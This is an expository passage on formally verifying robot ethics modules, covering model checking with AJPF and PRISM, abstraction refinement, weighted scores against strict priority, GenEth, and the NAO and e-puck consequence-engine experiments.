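Combining the measurements into one score makes the input smaller, if anything. If the verification environment supplied only a finished score for each of three actions, and each score had 300 possible values, the checker could search all 27 million combinations in 45 minutes. However, the checker could then prove only that the module always selects the action with the highest score.

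Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, show that this guarantees little. They staged a guessing game with two NAO robots, one of which again played the human. The human had to walk to one of two response buttons without knowing which was correct, but the robot knew. The robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button, and it predicted the result of each option for itself and for the human. It computed a value for each of them from the distance to the wrong button, using the same curve as before.

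When the robot ranked its options by the human's value, it pointed to the correct button whenever she set off towards the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code so that the robot used its own value, and it went straight to the correct button and sometimes blocked her way. In a third version, they put a minus sign in front of the human's value. The robot then pointed to the wrong button if she was heading for the correct one, and did nothing if she was heading for the wrong one.

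All three robots select the action with the highest score, so all three would pass the check. A useful property therefore has to refer to what happens to the human, and the checker needs the separate outcomes that the score combines. Vanderelst and Winfield, who ran the experiment, worried mainly about hackers and unscrupulous manufacturers, and they doubted that safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should have ethical modules.

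A score can also lead to the wrong choice when nobody intends harm. Suppose the human in the earlier experiment is walking towards the dangerous table and has given no order. The robot can stop her early, 75 cm from the table, but this leaves the robot only 25 cm from it. It can also stop her late from one side, 35 cm from the table, while staying well clear itself. Asimov's First Law favours the early rescue because it keeps the human further from danger. Under the 2017 formula, the early rescue leaves the human's safety level above the cut-off, so its score is the robot's own safety level, 0.50. The late rescue leaves her just below the cut-off, so its score is her safety level, 0.73. This is higher by more than the required 0.2, so the robot chooses the late rescue, which keeps it safer but puts her in more danger.

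An earlier version, in Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), *An architecture for ethical robots*, does not have this flaw. Its score is the sum of the two safety levels if the human is safe and has given no order, and otherwise the human's safety level alone. An action therefore scores above 0.75 if and only if it keeps her safety level above 0.75. The early rescue scores 1.49 and the late one still scores 0.73. The later formula added obedience to the score but lost this separation. Vanderelst and Winfield reported the behaviour they expected in all four experiments with each version, so the tests did not reveal the difference. The difference is also hard to see by reading the two formulas, which is the problem with human understanding that Bremner and colleagues had in mind.

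### Weights and strict priority

Both robots were supposed to put the human's safety before their own. Dennis and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can reproduce this ranking with suitable weights, and say the e-puck's programmers chose their weights to do so. Simple algebra determines how large the weights must be.

Let h be the harm to the human, r the harm to the robot and w the weight on the human, so that an action's total harm is w·h + r and the lowest total wins. The human has lexical priority if an action with a smaller h always wins, and r matters only when h is tied. Take two actions with h₁ < h₂. The first wins if

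w·h₁ + r₁ < w·h₂ + r₂, or w·(h₂ − h₁) > r₁ − r₂.

This must hold even when the two values of h are as close together as possible and the two values of r are as far apart as possible. So w must be greater than the range of the robot's harm scores divided by the smallest gap between the human's harm scores. If both are scored 0, 4 or 10, the range is 10 and the smallest gap is 4, so w must be more than 2.5.

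If w is 1, a collision totals 4 + 4 = 8, because it harms both the human and the robot, while a fall into the hole by the robot alone totals 10. The robot will then bump into her to save itself. This isn't necessarily a mistake. Dennis and colleagues regret that their engine, which ranks the human strictly first, cannot express such exceptions. They suggest that a robot might acceptably move too close to someone if this prevented its own destruction. A weight can express the exception, but nobody would guess from the numbers alone that the programmer makes one by setting w to 1 but not by setting it to 3.

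Dennis and Fisher argue more generally that ethical reasoning has several objectives and that human well-being is hard to capture in a function to be maximised. They describe an alternative called GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson built to learn ethical principles from professional ethicists. GenEth scores two options on each ethical feature, such as privacy or harm to a patient, and takes the differences. Inequalities divide the possible differences into regions, each with its preferred option. One case study with eight features had 13 regions. GenEth still uses numbers, but it can explain a decision by stating how the options compared on each feature and which part of the principle applied.

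Strict priority requires larger weights as the measurements become finer. If distances range from 0 to 3 metres in 1 cm steps, the range is 300 times the smallest gap, so w must exceed 300. Each further concern multiplies the largest weight again. With five concerns and 301 possible values for each, the weights can be 1, 301, 301², 301³ and 301⁴, the last of which is about 8.2 billion. The usual 64-bit floating-point format stores every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵, which is enough for the weighted totals of six such concerns but not seven.

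If distances are continuous, the gap between two actions can be arbitrarily small, so no weight is large enough to ensure that the human's safety always comes first. Suppose w is 1,000, and one action leaves the human a millimetre further from danger than another but the robot two metres closer to it. The millimetre counts for 1 and the two metres for 2, so the robot's safety decides. A larger weight makes the gap at which this happens smaller, but doesn't remove it. Few people would want a robot to destroy itself to keep a human one millimetre further from danger, so the example is as much an argument against strict priority over raw distances as against weights. Bremner and colleagues use thresholds partly so that small changes in sensor readings don't affect the robot's behaviour too much.

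Replacing the weighted sum with another formula would not help either. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function* (1954) that no numerical score can represent a lexical ranking over continuous quantities. The argument works even if the robot can only be safe or destroyed.

1. Suppose there is such a score, with higher values for better actions. For each distance d between the human and the danger, there are two scores: a lower one if the robot is destroyed and a higher one if it is safe. Between them lies an interval.
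2. The intervals for two different distances cannot overlap. If the human is further from danger, both scores must be higher than either score for the shorter distance.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, since there are fractions between any two numbers. Pick one from each interval. Because the intervals don't overlap, each distance gets a different fraction.
4. But mathematicians can arrange all fractions in a single list, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, whereas no such list can contain all the distances between 0 and 3 metres. There are not enough fractions to go round, so the score cannot exist.

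Debreu's theorem doesn't apply directly to a computer's distances, because they are finite in number, but counting gives a similar result. Two 64-bit distances, one for the human and one for the robot, have about 2¹²⁸ combinations, while a 64-bit score has only 2⁶⁴ values, so many combinations that a strict ranking would separate must share a score. A very large weight causes this through rounding. The human's term becomes so large that adding the robot's distance no longer changes the stored total, and the robot's safety stops counting even as a tie-breaker.

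## Replacing scores by a finite list of named outcomes

A strict ranking that no score can express over exact distances is easy to express over a short list of facts. If a robot records only whether the person falls in the hole and whether she collides with something, a model checker searches four cases for each action instead of 2⁶⁴. However, the robot then treats many different situations as the same one, and a proof about the four cases may not cover the real situations, depending on how the engineer groups them.

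### When a proof about the small model covers the real system

An abstraction is a smaller model in which one state stands for many states of the real system. To build one, an engineer chooses a finite set of abstract states and a function h that assigns every real state s to one of them. The real state might include a distance of 0.83 metres, for example, and h(s) might be "near". Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, describes the usual construction, existential abstraction, which has two rules:

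- An abstract state is initial if at least one of its real states is initial.
- Abstract state A has a transition to abstract state B if at least one real state in A has a transition to at least one real state in B.

Under these rules, applying h to each state of any real run s₀, s₁, s₂, … gives an abstract run, because the first rule makes h(s₀) an initial state and the second makes each step from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁) a transition. If the real run reaches a bad state, the abstract run reaches the abstract state that contains it. So if the checker searches the whole abstract model and never reaches an abstract state containing a bad one, no real run reaches a bad state.

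The argument extends to any property that must hold in every run, including properties with "eventually", as long as the facts mentioned in the property are the same throughout each abstract state. It doesn't extend to claims that a suitable run exists, such as that a robot can reach its charger, because the abstract model may contain runs that the real system lacks.

These extra runs arise because the second rule requires only one real state. Suppose A leads to B because of one real state in B, and B leads to C because of a different real state in B. The abstract model then has a path from A through B to C, but there may be no real run that follows it. If there is none and C contains a bad state, the checker returns a spurious counterexample, or false alarm.

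Grouping states by clock region, or grouping rotated noughts-and-crosses boards together, doesn't cause false alarms, because every state in a group must have a matching transition. Existential abstraction drops that requirement, so an engineer can make the groups as coarse as she likes and never miss an error, but coarser groups produce more false alarms.

### One distance and one threshold

The most common way to define h is predicate abstraction. The engineer lists true-or-false statements about the real state, called predicates, and puts two real states in the same group if the same predicates are true of both. With k predicates there are at most 2ᵏ abstract states, however many values the variables can take. *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (2017) adapts an older proof about existential abstraction to show that here too, a property that holds for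 all runs of the abstract model also holds for all runs of the real system.

Suppose a person starts at least 1.5 metres from a hole and walks towards it. A robot measures her distance d from the hole once a second, and she covers at most one metre between measurements. As soon as a measurement is below 1.5 metres, the robot steps into her path and she stops where she is. The property to prove is that d never falls to 0. Since d can be any real number, the state space is infinite.

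The obvious predicate is the robot's own threshold, "d < 1.5", which gives two abstract states, "far" and "near". A person who is far may stay far or become near, and a person who is near stays near. But "near" includes every distance below 1.5 metres, even 0, so the checker reports a counterexample in which a person who is far is in the hole a second later.

To find out whether this could really happen, a program can look for actual distances d₁ and d₂ that fit the path:

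d₁ ≥ 1.5, d₁ − 1 ≤ d₂ ≤ d₁, d₂ ≤ 0.

The first two conditions imply that d₂ is at least 0.5, which contradicts the third, so the counterexample is spurious. The calculation also supplies the fact that the abstraction lacked, "d ≥ 0.5", which follows from the earlier part of the path and rules out the end of it. Logicians call such an intermediate fact a Craig interpolant, and much of Rümmer's chapter is about computing interpolants automatically. Adding "d ≥ 0.5" as a second predicate splits "near" in two.

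| Abstract state | Distance from the hole | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| far | 1.5 m or more | far, near |
| near | from 0.5 m up to 1.5 m | near |
| at the edge | less than 0.5 m | at the edge |

The search now visits "far" and "near" and ends without reaching "at the edge", the only state that includes the hole. These two abstract states are enough to prove the property for every starting distance from 1.5 metres upwards and every walking speed up to a metre per second.

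If she could cover two metres between measurements, the same calculation would succeed with d₁ = 1.6 and d₂ = 0. The counterexample would then be genuine, because she would be in the hole before the robot had any reason to move.

This procedure is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It starts with few predicates or none, checks the abstract model, and stops if there is no counterexample or if the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise it adds predicates and tries again. Rümmer explains that a refinement rules out error paths of the same length as the spurious one, but longer or shorter ones may remain for later rounds. With an infinite state space, the rounds may never end. If they always did, the procedure would decide whether any program can reach a given state, which no algorithm can do. Researchers are still extending the method to new kinds of system. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction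 Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (2025), for instance, shows how to derive predicates from a spurious path so that the path is no longer a counterexample.

### Facts inside the robot

Engineers who verify robot agents have mostly chosen the predicates by hand and built them into the robot. In their 2013 work on satellites and rescue robots, Dennis and colleagues paired the agent with an "abstraction engine", a separate program that turns numbers from the control system into facts. The control system might store a vehicle's coordinates as real numbers, while the agent receives only a fact about whether the vehicle is reasonably close to where it should be. Dennis (2023) illustrates the idea in *Verifiable Machine Ethics* with two facts, "there is an obstacle" and "there is a path". The checker can then test whether the agent responds correctly to each of the four possible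 combinations.

The agent's rules never receive the distance, even on the real robot, so an agent with the same beliefs and goals acts the same way whether the obstacle is 3 cm away or 4. Merging the two situations therefore adds no false behaviour to the model of the agent, as it could if the abstraction existed only during the check. The verification environment can still cause false alarms if it supplies combinations of facts that no real situation produces, as happened with the inconsistent rankings given to the NAO robots' module. Dennis and colleagues accept that risk because a detailed model of the world tends to become so complex that it is very hard to check.

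This loss of detail affects the robot during operation as well as during the check. If it records only that "the person is within 1.5 metres of danger", it can't distinguish 1.4 metres from 10 cm, so it has no basis for choosing an action that leaves her at the greater distance.

### Regions cut from scores

A module can keep its numbers and still have finitely many cases if its rules only compare the numbers with fixed thresholds. GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), a program that learns ethical principles from ethicists' verdicts, works this way. It gives each action a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it.

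The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. It has five duties: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. Scored on these duties in that order, taking control gets (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver in charge gets (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The difference is (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), and the ethicist judges that the car should take control.

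GenEth begins with a rule that accepts every difference, which amounts to saying that all actions are equally good. It then raises the lower limits until the rule rejects the reverse of every verdict. In the first case the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist decides that the car should not interfere. The limit "autonomy at least −1" is enough for this verdict. The drifting driver breaks that limit, since taking control scores 2 worse on autonomy, so GenEth adds an alternative clause, "lane at least 1". After six cases, one action is preferable to another if the differences satisfy at least one of these clauses:

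- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- harm ≥ 1
- speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
- lane, autonomy, speed and harm all ≥ −1

Each name stands for the corresponding duty, so "harm ≥ 1" means the action does better at preventing harm. This clause lets a driver who is speeding to hospital with a passenger keep control.

The rule contains eight different inequalities. Each is either true or false, so they could sort the differences into 2⁸ = 256 classes, but only 108 are possible because a difference of at least 1 is also at least −1. The scores in the six cases allow 18,225 combinations of differences. If Anderson and Anderson had used real numbers, there would be infinitely many combinations but still only 108 classes, and a checker could have covered every combination by trying one from each class.

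Such a search would be worth running. Suppose the car can either stay in its lane and hit a bale of hay or leave the lane and miss it, and the two options differ by 2 on each of these duties and are equal on the rest. Staying satisfies "lane ≥ 1" and leaving satisfies "collision ≥ 1", so the rule prefers each action to the other. In GenEth, this means that the two actions are equally acceptable, a conclusion few ethicists would agree with.

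Anderson and Anderson tested their principles by putting 28 questions to five ethicists, one of whom had worked on the project. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 matched GenEth's. But 28 questions across four subjects can't cover every class, and Anderson and Anderson say that six cases don't capture everything one would expect of such a car. They expect further cases to refine the rule.

They also argue against weighted sums, citing their earlier proof that linear weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. But a weighted sum is enough for the driving example, where weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in the order of the duties above, reproduce all six verdicts. The advantage of the clauses in this example is that they show which consideration decided a case and divide the scores into a known, finite number of classes.

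### The 2015 consequence engine

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield removed the measurements from the input altogether. When the rebuilt engine simulates an action, it gets back a list of pairs such as (human, hole), meaning that a human falls into the hole. These declarative outcomes contain no distances or speeds. Dennis and Fisher later described the work as converting an evaluation based on metrics into logical reasoning about how severe an outcome is and who suffers it.

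Dennis and colleagues define the engine by its name, the name of the robot agent it serves, and six further parts:

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Environment | the real world, a simulation or a mixture of the two |
| Applicable actions | the actions the robot could take now |
| Annotated actions | the same actions, each with its predicted outcomes |
| Selected actions | the actions that remain after filtering |
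| Precedence order | the types of actor, most important first |
| Severity map | a whole number for each outcome, here 4 for a collision and 10 for the hole |

The engine follows two rules. Under the first, it simulates every applicable action and stores the outcomes. Under the second, it filters the actions by going through the types of actor in order of precedence. For each type, it adds up the severities of that type's outcomes under each remaining action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total.

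If T(a, x) is the total for actor x under action a, one filtering step reduces a set of actions A to

{a ∈ A : T(a, x) ≤ T(a′, x) for every a′ ∈ A}.

A finite set of totals always has a lowest member, so the engine always returns at least one action if it is given any to choose from. The NAO robots' module, in contrast, ended up selecting none.

Suppose the robot has three actions: wait, block the human's path, or block her at the edge of the hole and then slide in.

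| Action | Predicted outcomes | Human's total | Robot's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | (human, hole) | 10 | 0 |
| Block | (human, collision), (robot, collision) | 4 | 4 |
| Block at the edge | (human, collision), (robot, collision), (robot, hole) | 4 | 14 |

The engine compares the human totals first because humans come first in the precedence order. The lowest is 4, so the engine discards "wait", even though waiting gives the robot a total of 0. Of the two remaining actions, "block" has the lower total for the robot, so the engine selects it. If the programmer put the robot first, the engine would keep only "wait" and would never compare the human's outcomes. When several actions remain after both comparisons, a separate function picks the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

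Because severities are added up, several lesser harms can outweigh a greater harm to the same type of actor. Two collisions total 8, which is less than the severity of a fall, but three total 12, which is more. With three humans nearby, the engine would let one fall rather than collide with all three. This can't happen in the case study, which has only two humans.

The original engine counted only the worst outcome for each type of actor, according to Verifiable Autonomy's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), the project's open notebook. If two humans were about to fall and the robot could save only one, saving one and saving neither both scored 10, the value of a single fall. On 1 October 2014, Louise Dennis changed the engine to add severities. Saving one human now scores 14 (10 for the other's fall and 4 for a collision) and saving neither scores 20, so the robot saves the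 one it can.

### What the team proved on the grid

For the first verification, Dennis and colleagues placed the engine in a simulated world of five by five squares. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. In each time step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, while each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The simulator works out which squares the robot would cross. It returns (robot, hole) if one of them is the hole, and a collision for both the robot and the human if one of them contains a human. It returns (human, hole) if a human is on a square next to the hole. According to the notebook, a collision with the robot stops a human from going further.

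AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. The team could not prove that the humans never fall, because a human can fall. The robot can't reach its goal in one move, so it first goes to a far corner, the safe square nearest the goal. It makes this move before the humans have taken a step, so it can't yet detect any danger. If human 2 then moves next to the hole, the hole lies between her and the robot, and the robot would fall in before reaching her.

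The team then proved a conditional property. They had the environment report two more facts, whether a human was in danger and whether the robot had a safe path to that human. The robot's behaviour did not depend on these facts, but AJPF could refer to them. For human 1, written h1, and the robot r, the property is

□((B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □ ¬B(r, h1(hole))),

where ∧ means "and". Whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never believes from then on that she has fallen in. The paper's formula closes a bracket too early, so that the condition would require her to be in danger at every moment of the run. Since nobody is in danger at the start, that version would be true of any robot. The explanation in the text supports the version given here.

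AJPF proved the same property for human 2. Dennis and colleagues had not necessarily expected it to hold for both humans, because if both approach the hole together, the robot has to leave one at risk. But whenever this happened, the hole was between the robot and human 2, so the condition about a safe path was false and the property holds for human 2 even though she sometimes falls. They call this an artefact of the robot's first move and say the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally good squares.

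To find out how often human 2 falls, the team exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The paper reports that human 1 never falls and that human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875. However, the output in the notebook shows that the query that returned 0.71875 calculates the probability that human 2 is *never* in the hole. This suggests that she falls with a probability of 0.28125, or 9 in 32, and that the paper has the figure the wrong way round.

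The notebook also has the results from before the change to addition, when human 1 fell with probability 0.125 and both humans fell with probability 0.0625. After the change, both probabilities were 0, and the probability that human 2 fell was unchanged. The final model has only 58 states and 72 transitions.

Neither reading comes close to the results of the physical experiments, in which the e-puck saved both "humans" in 9% of runs and neither in 42%. On the grid, at least one always escapes the hole, and both escape in 28% or 72% of runs, depending on the reading. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their much cruder environment, where the robot can reach any square in a single step. The humans also move differently. The e-pucks playing them drove steadily towards the hole, whereas on the grid each step is a coin toss. The probabilities are therefore exact for the grid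 but poor estimates for a real robot.

### Verifying the engine in isolation

The second verification removed the grid so that the result would not depend on its geometry. The verification environment gave the engine four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, and assigned each one any subset of four outcomes: (human, hole), (robot, hole), (human, collision) and (robot, collision). Each action had 16 possible subsets, and AJPF explored all 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations across the four actions. The team also had to extend the engine to store the predicted outcomes and selected actions as beliefs, because AJPF's properties refer to beliefs.

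AJPF proved two properties about the order of priorities:

- If the engine selects a₁ and predicts that the human will fall in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.
- If the engine selects a₁ and predicts that the robot will fall in the hole, then every other action leads to the human falling, the robot falling or the human colliding with something.

Because the outcomes are names rather than distances, the engine receives one of the 65,536 combinations however inaccurate the simulator is, as long as there are four actions and these are the only outcomes. The proof therefore applies to any simulator and any room.

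Both properties can also be proved by hand. Suppose the engine selects a₁ although the human falls. The human's total under a₁ is then at least 10, and because the engine keeps only the actions with the lowest human total, it is at least 10 under every other action. A collision alone gives 4, so the human must fall under each of them too. For the second property, any other action has either a higher human total than a₁ or the same human total and a robot total of at least 10. In the first case something bad happens to the human, and in the second the robot falls. This argument works for any number of actions, while AJPF's proof covers exactly four.

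The hand proof, however, is about the engine's definition, while AJPF ran the program. If a programmer had accidentally entered 10 for a collision and 4 for a fall, the definition would still look right, but the engine would let the human fall to avoid a collision. AJPF would return that case as a counterexample.

A finite list of outcomes makes exhaustive search possible, but the list has to be short because the search was slow even at this size. Verifiable Autonomy records that checking one property took almost two hours, which is about nine combinations a second. At that rate, adding a fifth action would increase the time to about 32 hours. With four actions and a third kind of mishap for both the human and the robot, the check would take about three weeks.

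A check that uses a short list of outcomes can also miss mistakes. In the isolated check, (human, hole) is either present or absent for each action, so the check cannot represent two humans falling. The original engine, which counted only the worst outcome, would also have satisfied both properties. Yet on the grid it sometimes let human 1 fall, which the corrected version never did. The isolated check could detect this difference only if the environment supplied separate outcomes for each human, or at least the number who fall.

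In a blog post at the time, Dennis and colleagues described the work as "only preliminary" and the scenario in which they had proved correct selection as very abstract. In the paper, they also acknowledge the engine's limits. It ranks humans above the robot without exception, and it cannot take context into account, so an outcome is equally bad in all circumstances. They expect this to be too simple for a robot in someone's home, where the duty to respect privacy may conflict with the duty to report a problem. The engine also cannot work out ethical priorities for itself, so someone has to decide the ranking in advance.

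The engine also considers only one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless move may leave the robot with only bad options later. On the robot's first move on the grid, for example, nobody is in danger and every safe square has a total of 0, so the robot goes to the far corner, which is closest to the goal. One step later, human 2 is beside the hole and the robot can no longer reach her, even though the engine has applied its rules correctly both times.

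## Replacing scores by comparisons between actions

The NAO robot that Bremner and colleagues described in 2019 avoids the loss of detail that comes with named outcomes. Its simulator still measures the result of every action in metres and seconds, and ordinary Python code compares the measurements. But the ethical rules, which are the part that AJPF checks, receive only the results of the comparisons. A stored distance can have up to 2⁶⁴ values, but comparing two actions on any measurement has only three possible results: the first is better, the second is better, or neither is.

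The design still depends on numbers. Bremner and colleagues require any measurement added later to be numerical too, so that the module can compare actions and find a definite best one.

### The ranking and its thresholds

The rules follow Asimov's three laws of robotics. The First Law protects humans. The Second requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. Bremner and colleagues used the laws because they are simple and well known, but acknowledge the laws' obvious shortcomings.

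To compare two actions, the module works down this list and stops at the first item that separates them:

1. Which action leaves the human further from danger?
2. Which leaves the robot closer to the place where the human has ordered it to go?
3. Which leaves the robot further from danger?
4. If the human is far from danger, which action lets the robot wait longer at the point where it will intercept her? If she is close to danger, which requires less walking?

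The last item is an addition to Asimov's laws. A long wait allows more error in the predicted paths and walking times, and a long walk gives a NAO robot more chances to fall. The module selects an action only if it beats every other candidate.

The first three measurements each have a threshold beyond which a result is good enough. In most of the trials, this was 1.5 metres from danger for the human and for the robot, and half a metre from the ordered place. If both actions are good enough, they tie. If only one is, it is better. If neither is, the one with the better measurement wins, however small the difference. (The formal definition in the paper has its inequality signs reversed, but the explanation in words and the robot's behaviour fit the version given here.)

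Suppose the human orders the robot to go to a safe table and then sets off towards a dangerous one herself. The simulator returns these distances, in metres, for three possible actions:

| Action | Human from danger | Robot from safe table | Robot from danger | Robot's walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Intercept early | 1.9 | 1.42 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Intercept late | 1.6 | 1.40 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

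Obeying ranks below both interceptions because it leaves the human less than 1.5 metres from danger. The two interceptions tie on her safety, although one keeps her 30 cm further from danger. Neither brings the robot within half a metre of the safe table, so the module selects the late interception, which brings it 2 cm closer to the table than the early one. It doesn't use the last two columns. If the human had given no order, the module would skip the second item on the list and select the early interception, because that keeps the robot 1.6 metres from danger, which is far enough, while the late interception keeps it only 1.2 metres away.

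In this example, 2 cm of progress towards a table the robot won't reach outweighs 40 cm of its own safety. The thresholds make small differences irrelevant only when both results are good. When both are bad, the module applies strict priority to exact distances, with the same odd consequences as before. An engineer could at least find the cause quickly, because the robot's log records the comparisons behind every choice.

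### Five trials with two NAO robots

Bremner and colleagues tested the module with a second NAO playing the human. Two objects stood on the far side of the arena, and the researchers designated one of them dangerous. The NAO playing the human walked at about 2 cm per second and the ethical robot at about 4 cm per second, so the ethical robot had time to get in front of it. Four cameras tracked both robots, and the ethical layer re-evaluated its choice of action about once a second.

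The robot predicts the human's destination by extending a straight line in the direction she is walking and picking the object nearest to that line. When the planner has to add interception points, it takes the earliest point on her path that the robot can reach in time, then two evenly spaced points further along.

| Trial | Human | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | stands still | dangerous object, no order | went to the safe object instead |
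| Obedience | stands still | dangerous object, on her order | went to the dangerous object |
| Rescue | walks to the dangerous object | safe object, no order | intercepted her, then went to the safe object |
| Rescue despite an order | walks to the dangerous object | dangerous object, on her order | intercepted her, then obeyed |
| Rescue with tie-breakers | walks to the dangerous object | safe object, no order | intercepted her later on her path, then went to the safe object |

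In the first rescue, the module compared five actions: going to either object or to any of the three interception points. Going to either object or to the last interception point would have left the human within 1.5 metres of danger. The other two points would have kept her far enough away but put the robot too close, so the module chose the one less dangerous for the robot. The simulated walking times were somewhat wrong, so the robot approached from the side instead of meeting her on her path. She still stopped, because her collision avoidance halted her whenever the other robot came within half a metre. The robot recalculated its target throughout the walk, which compensated for the poor predictions.

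The first four trials ran without the tie-breakers. For the fifth, the team switched them on and lowered both danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, because the arena was too small for the tie-breakers to work properly at 1.5 metres. The first two interception points were now good enough for both the human and the robot, and the module chose the second because it allowed a longer wait. The robot met the human on her path, but much closer to the dangerous object than before. Both changes were necessary for this result. With the old thresholds, the module would have decided between the two points based on the robot's own safety before reaching the tie-breaker.

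Bremner and colleagues report one run of each trial and describe it as representative of several with the same settings. They give no success rates, so the trials show that the robot can follow each law but not how reliably it does so. No trial included a second human, the situation that made the e-puck dither. The work has stayed in the laboratory. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) wrote that no real-world ethical robots existed and that none seemed likely for some years.

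### From Python to AJPF

BDIPython, the library that the team wrote for the robot, stores an agent's beliefs in a Python dictionary, a table that pairs names with values. Bremner and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that pairing "danger_close" with 1 means the agent believes the human is close to danger, and pairing "task" with a list of three names means the agent believes those three tasks are available.

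Each BDIPython rule consists of two Python functions, a guard and a body. The library also offers a special guard that picks the best item from a list, using a comparison function supplied by the programmer. The ethical decision module has two rules that use this special guard. One applies when the human is close to danger and breaks ties by walking distance, and the other applies when she isn't and breaks ties by waiting time.

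AJPF can't run Python, and Python has no official mathematical definition of what its programs do. The team therefore had to define the behaviour of a BDIPython agent themselves, by building a model of its reasoning cycle in Java. They also restricted the programs that their translator accepts:

- A rule's body can only be a sequence of simple instructions, without loops or branches.
- A guard can only combine beliefs and goals with "and", "or" and "not", apart from the special guard that picks the best item.
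- A comparison function must be a chain of if-statements. Their conditions are made of smaller Python expressions, such as "x is better than y for the human's safety".

The translator preserves the chain of if-statements, which puts the laws in order, but leaves out the code that evaluates the smaller expressions, so the model contains no distances or thresholds. When the agent needs the value of such an expression during a check, the verification environment supplies it, and the agent stores it separately from its beliefs.

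As a result, a proof holds for any thresholds, so the team could lower them for the fifth trial without invalidating it. But the proof doesn't cover the code that applies the thresholds. If that code had the inequality signs reversed, as the printed definition does, the robot would prefer actions that bring the human closer to danger, and AJPF would still report no errors.

The translation is reusable, because a programmer who follows the restrictions only has to supply the program and a list of its sensor inputs and Python calculations. According to *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024), the software package that contains AJPF still includes the system from the NAO work, though the manual doesn't document it.

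### An environment that assumes nothing

Dennis uses a car's cruise control to illustrate how to build a verification environment. The program receives two facts, that the journey has started and that the car is at the speed limit. If the environment simulated the motorway by raising the speed a fixed amount at each step while the car accelerates, the program would have only one possible run, and model checking would reveal no more than executing it once. Varying the acceleration by a random decimal number would create far too many runs to search.

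Dennis's environment instead returns a random subset of the two facts after each of the car's actions, and AJPF explores all four subsets each time. But accelerating has no effect on the speed in this environment, so AJPF rejects the claim that a car that accelerates will eventually reach the speed limit. To prove anything about reaching the limit, an engineer has to include the link between accelerating and speed as a condition in the property.

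Bremner and colleagues call such an environment unconstrained. Their environment randomly sets whether the agent believes that danger is close, and it returns a random result for every comparison. The comparisons of danger to the human, the ordered objective and danger to the robot can each favour either action or neither. The team assumed that two actions never have exactly the same walking distance or waiting time, so each of those comparisons has only two possible results.

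Bremner and colleagues don't report how many different inputs this makes, but the number follows from their description. With two actions, there are two possibilities for the belief about danger, three for each of the three laws and two for each tie-breaker:

2 × 3³ × 2² = 216.

A person could write them all out in an afternoon.

### Three properties for three laws

AJPF checked the version of the module that takes orders into account and uses the tie-breakers. No trial tested this combination, because the first four ran without tie-breakers and the human gave no order in the fifth.

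The properties use the operator P from AJPF's property language. As Dennis and colleagues define it, P(x) is true if x holds in the agent's environment, whether or not the agent believes it. Here, P(x) means that the environment has returned x as the result of a comparison. The notation a ≺ₕ b means that action a is better than action b for the human's safety, and ≺ₒ and ≺ᵣ mean the same for the ordered objective and the robot's safety. The label "current" marks the action the module has selected.

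**First Law.** If the module selects a₁, then a₂ is not better for the human's safety:

□(B(r, current(a₁)) → ¬P(a₂ ≺ₕ a₁)).

**Second Law.** If the module selects a₁ although a₂ is better for carrying out the order, then a₁ is better for the human's safety:

□((B(r, current(a₁)) ∧ P(a₂ ≺ₒ a₁)) → P(a₁ ≺ₕ a₂)).

**Third Law.** If the module selects a₁ although a₂ is better for the robot's safety, then a₁ is better for the human's safety or for carrying out the order (∨ means "or"):

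□((B(r, current(a₁)) ∧ P(a₂ ≺ᵣ a₁)) → (P(a₁ ≺ₕ a₂) ∨ P(a₁ ≺ₒ a₂))).

These formulas follow the paper's verbal explanations because the printed formulas for the First and Third Laws have some misplaced symbols. As printed, the First Law formula would forbid the robot to select an action that is better for the human. The printed formulas also refer to a belief called "current_plan", whereas the agent's rules add one called "current_task". If the verification files had the same mismatch, the condition in each formula would never be true, and any program would satisfy all three. Bremner and colleagues deposited these files in the University of Liverpool's data catalogue in February 2019, so readers can look up which formulas AJPF checked.

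The corrected properties do follow from the ranking. If the module selects a₁ over a₂, then a₁ is better on the first item where they differ. The human's safety comes first in the ranking, so a₂ can't be better there, and the First Law property holds. If a₂ is better for the order, a₁ must be better for the human's safety, which is the only earlier item. If a₂ is better for the robot's safety, a₁ must be better for either the human's safety or the order.

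This argument concerns only the two actions being compared, so it applies regardless of how many other actions there are. AJPF's search adds evidence that the translated program follows the ranking. As Dennis and Fisher later stressed, neither the argument nor the search shows that the ranking matches the values of the people affected.

### From seconds to days

With two actions, AJPF explored 1,192 states and proved the three properties in 43, 48 and 52 seconds on a desktop computer. With three actions in the unconstrained environment, the model became too large, and the team stopped the check after a week.

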